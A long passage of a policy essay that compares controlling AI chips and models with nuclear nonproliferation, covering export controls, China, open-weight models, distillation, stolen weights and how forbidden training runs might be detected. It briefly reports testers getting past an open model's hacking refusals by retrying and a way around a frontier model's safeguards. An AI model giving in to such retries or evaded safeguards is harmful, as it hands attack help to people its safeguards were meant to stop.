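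Belfield compares chip suppliers with the makers of nuclear equipment, not with the makers of fissile material, so his numbers don't quite support his conclusion. They are still a good reason to think that withholding chips would be easier than withholding centrifuge parts, as the coalition against Iran was trying to do. Horowitz and Kahn overstate how hard the nuclear regime was to get around. They stress that nuclear raw materials are finite and found in few places, but enrichment was the hard part, and several governments learned to do it.

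Much of the disagreement is about what "excludable" means. Ansari uses it to mean that governments can restrict access to chips now, while Horowitz and Kahn use it to mean that nobody could find a way around the restriction later. Chips can easily meet the first definition without meeting the second. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favors controlling chips, concedes that countries could eventually set up their own production, which would remove the opportunity for control.

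The size of the forbidden run matters even more than the definition. A project that wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs around 146,000 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips. A rich government could find the $4.6 billion to buy them, but it would have to spend nearly all of it on products that depend on TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers. Unless it is China, it could not realistically make that many chips itself within a few years. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject the nuclear model for AI in general, but they accept that governments could limit who builds the most advanced models. They estimate that the US and China have more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. At this scale Belfield's argument is stronger, at least for now.

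At the proposed limit, the sceptics' case is stronger. About 290 chips and $9 million are within reach of a university, a medium-sized company or almost any government. Many of them already own that many chips, so a coalition that stopped all sales would still not prevent them from starting a run. This is why the MIRI agreement also requires owners to bring their chips to monitored sites. Forbidding these runs is more like registering every large machine tool in the world than withholding uranium.

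On the drafters' assumptions, a leak at this level does little harm for now, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't dangerous yet. But they also expect smaller runs to become dangerous in time, and the supply chain helps least with those runs.

Nuclear suppliers could also sell the harmless part of the technology. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run a power plant on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. This let the Security Council exempt light-water reactors from its sanctions on Iran. AI chips have no equivalent harmless version, because the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a new model.

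Belfield describes a possible substitute in which manufacturers limit how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. This would make it hard to combine thousands of them for a large training run, so exporters could sell the limited chips to countries they don't trust with ordinary ones. This might work against frontier projects, but it would do less against a run at the proposed limit, where a few hundred slower connections may be tolerable.

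### The chips that companies have already bought

Data centers already hold millions of AI chips, and a ban on new sales would leave all of them in place. When the Security Council first sanctioned Iran, hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry owned a centrifuge, so a ban on new sales covered most of the problem.

The danger from existing chips depends on how many are outside monitoring, whatever share of the total they make up. Scher and colleagues are therefore right to reject the argument that the existing stock will matter less because companies keep buying newer and faster chips, which will soon make it a small share of the total. If the world had only a million H100s and inspectors located 99 percent of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for 34 simultaneous runs at the 10^24 limit.

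Barnett reports that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of existing computing power, which would help with enforcement. He still thinks that tracking new chips from the factory would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Some of the chips already sold are in military facilities that governments won't want foreigners to enter. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it starts, so a long public negotiation could make the problem worse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that chips are harder to detect at ports than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive.

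Belfield is less worried about stockpiles because chips go out of date within months or years, so a company that can't buy the next generation falls behind its competitors. This is a good argument about a race, but joint suppression is supposed to end the race. If the leaders have stopped training larger models, a third party only has to exceed a fixed limit, and a five-year-old H100 performs as many operations as a new one for as long as it works. AI chips typically last a few years, so the old stock would shrink, but it would probably last long enough for several forbidden training runs.

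Chips could in principle enforce the rules themselves, for example by counting their own operations, but no chip in use today has a mechanism for this that would withstand a determined owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years, but only once governments know where the chips are.

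Scher and colleagues also consider a more drastic option, in which governments shut down the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would make computing power almost as hard to acquire as fissile material. They decided against this because people would lose the AI services they already use. They instead propose keeping the hardware, accepting a shorter warning time, and relying on inspections and force to compensate.

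### China would be both a partner and a target

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, and the controls also extend to ASML's EUV machines. By contrast, China was already a recognized nuclear power when the Security Council voted to deny nuclear technology to Iran, so it gave up very little by helping to keep others out.

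The embargo has encouraged China to build an alternative supply that would weaken future embargoes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) mentions the Mate60 Pro, a smartphone that Huawei released in 2023 despite years of American restrictions. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, made the phone's main processor without EUV machines by using older lithography equipment in more steps. That method is slow and wastes more chips, so it is a poor way to catch up with TSMC, but it shows that advanced chips can be made without EUV machines, at a higher cost. Chinese engineers are also trying to develop their own EUV machines.

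Huawei also makes AI chips, and its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of them. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft lists the CloudMatrix among the systems too large to remain outside monitoring. If each of its chips were three quarters as fast as an H100, a single CloudMatrix could complete a run at the 10^24 limit in about 100 days. Frontier runs would take hundreds of these systems, and their supply depends on how many working chips SMIC can make.

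Estimates of how soon China could do without foreign suppliers are vague. In September 2024, Belfield thought it was years away, possibly decades. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues described the Chinese supply chain as emerging, with some notable AI chips already produced. Ansari, writing in April 2026, expected the concentration that makes chip control possible to last about as long as developing the secure chips would take. None of them gives a date, and planners who need the chokepoint to hold for decades shouldn't assume that it will.

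If China could make all the chips it needed, the present American embargo would fail. But if China sincerely wanted to help stop third parties, its factories would just be a second supply for the coalition to control. Two governments, instead of one, would then have to refuse a customer. At the 10^24 limit, a single shipment of a few hundred chips would be enough for a training run.

As a member of the MIRI agreement, China could presumably buy Nvidia's best chips again, under monitoring. But the stricter rule for chipmaking machines would give the United States a veto over ASML's sales to China. Chinese fabs would have to accept international monitoring or stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

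The Chinese government might find this hard to accept. It would have to depend on foreign suppliers for longer, under an agreement that the United States could leave with a year's notice. Beijing would see its own factories as insurance against a US withdrawal, while the United States would see them as a head start for China if the agreement collapsed. The two governments would have to settle this disagreement before they could expect anyone else to respect their embargo.

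### The suppliers are third parties too

The American and Chinese governments don't control most of the chokepoint directly. ASML is in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, the leading memory makers in South Korea, and many other suppliers in Japan. Belfield treats this as an advantage because all four are American allies or partners and an agreement would need active help from only a few governments.

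Supplier governments have helped so far, Belfield writes, partly because they share American concerns about China's capabilities and partly because of their ties to the United States. The first reason wouldn't apply if China joined the effort. Dutch officials would then be keeping lithography machines from Brazil or India, with China's help and partly on China's instructions, rather than from a country that worries them. Belfield suggests that supplier governments might still cooperate because they come to fear unregulated frontier AI themselves, and because they don't want a "compute haven" to undercut their rules as tax havens do. These motives could be strong enough, but nobody has tested them.

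American policy has also been hard to follow. President Trump scrapped the previous administration's main rule on AI chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, while members of Congress pushed to tighten them. Chatham House reports that such reversals disrupt planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and it advises America's partners to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control. Many of these partners already fund their own AI projects. If they joined an embargo, they would have to enforce a ban that also applied to them.

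Iran and North Korea made nothing that the countries sanctioning them needed for their own nuclear programs. If the United States and China tried to stop a South Korean AI project, South Korea could threaten to withhold memory chips from both. It couldn't easily continue alone, because its own fabs need Dutch lithography machines. The other suppliers are in a similar position. Each controls an essential step and depends on the rest, so any one of them could seriously damage the coalition's chip supply but couldn't replace it.

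The suppliers would therefore have to agree to the embargo, and they have enough leverage to ask for something in return. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might get seats on the Executive Council, and their rules would give each seat a veto. The Netherlands is an obvious candidate. Taiwan would be far harder to seat, because China claims the island as its territory and would have to accept it as an equal on the body that decides what TSMC may sell.

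## Can a project cut off from chips get the capability another way?

Iran, North Korea and Libya all bought enrichment technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which built its enrichment program on them. From the late 1980s, he and a network of middlemen sold designs and parts to the three countries, and also sold Libya drawings of a warhead. The network collapsed after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on Pakistani television a few months later.

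Khan's customers still had to make their own bomb-grade uranium. That takes thousands of centrifuges spinning at high speed for months, and a plant that turns uranium into a gas to feed them. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 but didn't announce until April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level a power reactor uses. Libya gave up its program in December 2003 with much of its equipment still in crates. The designs saved Khan's customers years of research, but other governments could still slow them down by targeting the machines and materials they needed.

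An AI project can copy a finished model as well as its design. A model's weights are a file, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, also see copying as a weakness in the nuclear comparison, because people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely. A project that can't buy chips therefore has several other ways to get a capable model, though all of them still require some chips.

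### Downloading an open-weight model

The simplest way is to download a model whose weights its developer has published. The project skips the training run and needs only enough chips to run the model, which Barnett puts at a handful. The developer can't ban a user or see what anyone does with the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the built-in safeguards did little to hinder its testers. One model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

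But the free models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the older closed one rather than just come close enough that the difference could be due to chance. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

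AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability.

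These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, so outside indexes can't include them.

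The gap can also shrink suddenly. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The release makes a long lead harder to count on, but it doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, because general benchmarks are a poor guide to hacking ability.

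The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data for early 2026 all came from Chinese companies. Under joint suppression, China would be one of the enforcers and could order those companies to stop releasing weights, so new open models would have to come from elsewhere. But the two powers couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded, so every third-party project would start from the last good model released before the ban.

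Horowitz and Kahn add that if free models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. They count this against the nuclear approach, because free models leave no small group of companies to control. But it also helps enforcers, because a government that is content with a downloaded model doesn't need to build a frontier one.

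### Distillation

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the useful answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this on a small scale in 2024, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

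Developers everywhere use the technique, often on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese labs had held 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called these campaigns the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement," CyberScoop reported.

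China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless. Its spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

People also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The AI newsletter Interconnects argues that it contributed at most a little to Kimi K3. The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* quotes Charles O'Neill of Baseten, an American company that sells access to Chinese models,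 as saying that the usual story is exaggerated. Most of these people have an interest in the answer. Losing ground to copying is less embarrassing for American companies than losing it to better engineering, and Baseten benefits if the models it sells aren't considered stolen.

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation could make up a tenfold difference. Epoch AI's weak guess, based on patchy evidence, is that distillation probably cuts the compute needed across a broad range of skills severalfold, but not tenfold. The savings on a single skill can be much larger, and reached several orders of magnitude in one experiment with mathematics problems.

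A small model can learn only part of what a larger model can do. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A model with 14 billion weights trained on its answers scored 59.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. A project that distills a model this way also needs a model to start from, chips to train it and, for strong reasoning, a lot of further training by trial and error. Distillation therefore lets a project get more capability from a given number of chips, but the project still needs chips.

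Distillation also needs a teacher model. The leading companies could offer their best models only to customers they trust, which would hurt foreign distillers along with everyone else they excluded. But an open-weight model can also be the teacher, as DeepSeek-R1 was in that experiment, and its developer can't cut off people who run their own copies. A project could also keep training on answers it has already collected.

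China would have to change its position on distillation to help with any of this. When American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the regulators defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. Having publicly defended the technique, China would find it awkward to punish Brazil or India for using it.

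### Stolen weights and rented chips

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would get the whole model with no lag. The thief would still need chips to run it, and wouldn't necessarily learn how to train the next one. Stolen weights go out of date within months while the leading developers keep improving their models. A halt would make theft more worthwhile, because a stolen copy of the last frontier model would stay at the frontier.

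Theft is much harder to measure than the open-model lag, because a careful thief wouldn't publish results and the victim might not notice. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

A project that can't import chips may still be able to rent access to them through a cloud provider. Ansari points out that export controls don't by themselves prevent foreign customers from doing this. A run at MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 290 H100s for 100 days, which is a large order but not an extraordinary one. Epoch AI mentions renting as one way for Chinese labs to get more compute, but doesn't estimate how much they rent.

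Providers can check who their customers are, as banks do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Providers can also monitor what their machines are doing. Ansari cites software that uses signs such as power use and network traffic to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when customers aren't trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who are. A customer turned away by one provider can also split its work among several others, so providers would need to share what they find.

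Countries can pay a foreign plant to enrich uranium for them, much as an AI project can rent chips from a cloud provider. The plant's operators know exactly how enriched the uranium is before they hand it over, but a cloud provider may see only that its chips are in use.

Joint suppression would close most of this route if it worked as planned, because a project could rent unmonitored chips only in a country outside the agreement. Today's export controls don't, since China's developers can still rent many chips in other countries over the internet.

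### Needing less compute

A project can also wait for better methods to shrink the run it needs. Suppose the compute that a given capability requires falls threefold a year, in line with the estimate MIRI's drafters use. Three years from now, a run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take:

10^24 ÷ 3^3 = 10^24 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The 16 H100s that anyone could own without monitoring perform 6.34 × 10^15 FLOP a second when they run at 40 percent of their peak. They would need:

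3.7 × 10^22 ÷ (6.34 × 10^15) ≈ 5.8 million seconds

Chips that would take five years to do the run with today's methods could do it in about 68 days three years from now if the computing required fell threefold a year, because the requirement would be 27 times smaller. If it fell sixfold a year, the requirement would be 216 times smaller and the run would take less than nine days.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Size of the run after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the run is below 10^22 FLOP |
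|---|---|---|---|
| threefold | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | about ten weeks | about 4.2 |
| sixfold | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | about eight and a half days | about 2.6 |

The last column matters because the MIRI agreement leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted. Unless the Executive Council lowered the limits, a capability that the agreement forbids anyone to train today would become legal to train without permission in two and a half to just over four years. Each reduction would bring more ordinary chip owners under inspection.

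How fast training gets more efficient is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 scored higher 21 months later with about a sixth of that, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. Another pair of models implies a much faster rate. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from the previous July, with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. But Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative and thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. Some of the savings in newer models may also come from distillation, which depends on someone else having trained a larger model first. A planner couldn't responsibly use these numbers to set a limit meant to last ten years.

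Progress would probably slow under joint suppression. Epoch AI notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, partly to test whether new methods still work at a large scale, and that the companies with the most compute have made many of the most important discoveries. A project with 16 chips would have fewer discoveries to copy once those companies stopped. It might also gain less from a new method than a frontier company would, because, as Epoch AI also notes, some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones.

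The proposals would ban research to prevent the discovery of better methods, and Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. The ban would probably stop the big companies, which employ many people and need many chips. It would be less effective against a few mathematicians in a country outside the agreement. Governments could still limit the spread of nuclear weapons after the secrets of bomb-making got out, because they kept some control over uranium. In AI, better knowledge directly reduces the number of chips a project needs, so the ban on research has to hold for the ban on chips to keep working.

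### Catching up and overtaking

According to Epoch AI, only original research can put a lab ahead of the frontier. Copying other labs' methods and distilling their models mainly help it catch up. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with much less compute. But even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the rival continued to advance.

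If the worry is who builds superintelligence first, this is fairly reassuring while the leaders are racing, because a project that relies on copying will get there after them. It is less reassuring under the halt that MIRI wants, because the leaders would stop advancing and a copier could catch up in months. It would then have nobody left to copy and would need its own ideas and large training runs to go further, so withholding chips would be most useful at that point. Epoch AI doubts that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference, though it doesn't rule this out if someone makes a big breakthrough.

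If the worry is misuse, a model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as harmful when the tenth group gets it as when the first does. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon 61 years after the United States did, and the delay did little to reassure its neighbors. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before everyone has similar tools without the safeguards. That lag of four to seven months is long enough to repair some important software, but probably too short for every hospital and water company to install the repairs.

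Joint suppression might still help against misuse by stopping models from becoming more dangerous, but it could do very little about abilities that open-weight models already have. Because Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about what terrorists and pariah states could do with such abilities, the speed of copying is a bigger problem for their plan than for MIRI's.

### Withholding the finished model

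In June 2026 the United States tried to deny foreigners access to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on a Tuesday. That Friday, 12 June, it received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

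Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards so that it would help find weaknesses in software. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and it didn't think this justified withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It complied anyway, shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans, instead of trying to separate its customers by nationality. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

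The order took effect far faster than anything the Security Council could do to Iran's centrifuges. Anthropic could withdraw the models at once because customers used them through its service and didn't have the weights. The same order would have achieved nothing against GLM-5.2, which anyone can run on their own machines. The order was also blunt, because companies that had built Fable 5 into their software lost it the same day, whereas a country that buys reactor fuel usually has some in storage if a supplier cuts it off. A foreign government watching this would have a new reason to want its own model, or at least an open-weight one that the US government can't switch off.

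The order could also have cut off distillation, since a developer can't collect answers from a model that nobody can use. But it couldn't retrieve answers people had saved in the three days before the order. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of trying to steal Fable's proprietary functions by distillation.

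## Could outsiders see a forbidden AI project in time?

Before the United States and China could sanction, sabotage or bomb a third-party AI project, they would have to find it. They would probably notice a project as large as today's frontier ones while it was being built. They might never notice a project just above the limit in the MIRI agreement, because it would fit in one room. The searches for Iranian and North Korean nuclear sites show that outsiders can learn a lot about a program its owners want to hide, but can also quickly lose track of it.

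### How inspectors look for a bomb program

Nuclear inspection begins with each government reporting how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and IAEA inspectors check the figures on site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes much of this work as simple. Inspectors count containers, measure them, and tip cans to feel whether they weigh enough. They pick items at random for closer tests, so an operator can't know which cans would be safe to tamper with. After checking a container, they can seal it or leave a camera pointed at it instead of measuring it again. The agency aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting the removal of the most sensitive material from a declared site.

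Inspectors and intelligence agencies use satellite images, informants and trade records to look for undeclared plants. Nuclear work also leaves tiny particles, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. False statements can help too, because inspectors can check their details. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed a different purpose. Syria also stopped the deliveries after an Israeli airstrike destroyed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

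A nuclear explosion is the hardest sign of a weapons program to hide. About 300 stations monitor the ground, sea and air for the waves it produces and sample the air for radioactive particles. But a test gives warning late: when North Korea set off its first device in 2006, other governments had already failed to stop it from building one.

### What outsiders found, and when

In 1992, inspectors learned from laboratory analysis of samples from North Korea's Yongbyon site that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Routine inspection succeeded in that case, but the best-known discoveries since then have been made in other ways.

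An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence agencies had been watching it, and Iran had told the IAEA about it only days before. Neither plant had started enriching uranium when it was exposed, so other governments had years to respond.

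Outsiders did worse in North Korea. American officials had suspected it of enriching uranium since at least 2002, but they did not know where. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in an old fuel-fabrication building, on a site that foreign satellites had photographed for years. A small AI project would resemble this hall more than Fordow, because it could also go into an existing building.

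Baker reports that the IAEA's basic safeguards agreements repeatedly failed to reveal undeclared plants, although outsiders discovered each weapons program, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. Baker reports no known major failure of the stronger version, which adds the Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but only a few countries are known to have tried to cheat it, and any country that succeeded would not be counted.

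### Iran's missing uranium

The IAEA last had a good picture of Iran's uranium in June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, and the United States joined in nine days later. The inspectors left, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. A September agreement to let the inspectors back lasted ten weeks. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again.

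The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates the stock on the day the bombing started. It included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. Since the IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, this would be enough for about ten bombs:

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, has said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium could be enough for as many as ten nuclear bombs, PBS reported. The agency doesn't know how much of the stock is left or where it is.

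According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Grossi wrote in the agency's report of 13 November 2026 that he still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Inspectors have also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Before the war they inspected Iranian facilities almost every day, but since February 2026 they have seen only the Bushehr power plant.

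IAEA inspectors have never seen Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant, and the agency planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Satellites have filled only some of the gap. The IAEA saw vehicles coming and going at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it couldn't tell from the images what they carried. In November 2026 an American think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, used satellite images to date the road and tunnels at a new underground site between two known nuclear sites. It could not tell what they were for, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground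 facility* (2026). The US State Department has turned to informants, offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but they also ended the inspections that could have established what survived. Iran, Russia and China told the IAEA's board in November that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats stopped, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The MIRI agreement allows military strikes on forbidden data centers, so a coalition that used them could likewise have to work out how many chips had survived without inspectors on the ground.

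In Iran, inspectors knew to within a few kilograms how much nuclear material they had lost track of, but nobody has a comparable inventory of the world's AI chips. Rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for the size of their training runs, and Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check those figures.

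### Power, heat and buildings

Electricity use is probably the most useful outward sign of an AI project, since every operation on a chip takes power. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis draws about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. That includes cooling, networking and the rest of the servers, while an H100 chip alone uses at most about 0.7 kilowatts.

A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s, and one at MIRI's limit of 10^24 takes about 290. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip they would need:

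29,000 × 1.5 kW = 43,500 kW ≈ 44 MW

290 × 1.5 kW = 435 kW ≈ 0.4 MW

The larger project uses about as much electricity as 36,000 American homes. A power company has to plan for a customer of that size and may have to build a substation. The smaller one uses about as much as 360 homes, which is less than many factories and universities use. Actual training runs have used even less. Training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, Ansari reports, an average of 150 kilowatts.

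Chips turn nearly all of this electricity into heat, so infrared cameras can help find an undeclared data center without records from the power company. A 44-megawatt site also needs a lot of cooling equipment, which shows up in ordinary satellite photographs. But the 290 chips would fill about 37 servers, and their heat would be hard to tell from that of any busy building.

Power use and heat roughly indicate how many chips are running, but not what they are computing. Computers that model the climate or simulate molecules also run hot for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors searching by power use would mistake such work for AI training. Without one, nobody knows how many innocent laboratories inspectors would visit for each forbidden project they found.

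Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the world could keep track of its ten largest data centers, because each costs billions of dollars. He writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that he expects the top 100 to be much harder to track and the top 1,000 harder still. A cluster of 290 H100s would probably be too small to make any of these lists.

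### Orders, people and announcements

Intelligence agencies monitor purchases of nuclear equipment, and a large order for chips could reveal an AI project in the same way. Few companies make AI chips, so their sales records would identify most of the big buyers. The records are less useful for finding chips that changed hands after the first sale.

Customs officers would also find AI chips harder to detect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation that a detector can sometimes pick up through a closed container. A chip that is switched off emits no such radiation, and it looks like other electronics on an X-ray. Training a model also leaves no particles for inspectors to collect with a cloth. Inspectors could identify chips by serial number, as they already do with nuclear fuel assemblies, but they would need physical access to the chips.

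People can also reveal a secret project. Baker counts whistleblowers, spies and "loose-lipped accomplices" among those who have exposed secret weapons work. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, any of whom might talk, but a project with 290 chips might employ only a few dozen.

Companies usually advertise their best models, and developers of open-weight models have to publish theirs, so both are easy to find. But once an open-weight model is published, anyone can download the weights. A government that wanted a model for its own intelligence service would have no reason to announce it. It could test the model in the building where it trained it, without the seismic signal that can reveal a nuclear test.

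### What the chips are doing

After outsiders find a data center, they still need to know whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an old one. The same chips do both. Training tends to keep power use high and steady for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day. However, a busy service can look much like a training run from outside.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a government acting alone can see the broad outlines of another country's AI effort, including its investment in chips and power, but probably can't reliably tell what computations it is running. Hackers and spies can learn a great deal, but they are unlikely to provide a dependable view of everything a rival's data centers are doing.

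A better training method would be even harder to detect. The evidence for it might be a few pages of notes, and the method would make all the other signs of a project harder to detect by reducing the chips and power it needs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 290 chips and 435 kilowatts today would take 11 chips and 16 kilowatts in three years.

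### Is there a moment when someone crosses the line?

A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and a test proves that it does, but AI capability is a matter of degree. A model may get slightly better at hacking with each round of training, without any single event that shows it has become dangerous. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that arms inspectors have often needed to ask only whether a substance was present. AI inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A government that didn't want to act could always claim that a project wasn't dangerous yet.

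Uranium enrichment, like AI training compute, is a matter of degree, so negotiators had to choose a limit. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent, which is suitable for power-plant fuel, while a bomb takes about 90 percent. Uranium at 3.68 percent is hardly more dangerous than uranium at 3.67 percent, but when Iran exceeded the limit, inspectors could measure it and other governments could call it a breach. A limit of 10^24 FLOP could work the same way, even if some models above it were harmless.

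This reply is right about the law, but a rule about FLOP would be harder to apply than one about enrichment. Experts knew roughly how far 3.67 percent enrichment was from a bomb, but nobody knows how far 10^24 FLOP is from a dangerous model. An inspector can also measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but can't determine from a finished model how many operations were used to train it.

### How much warning would there be?

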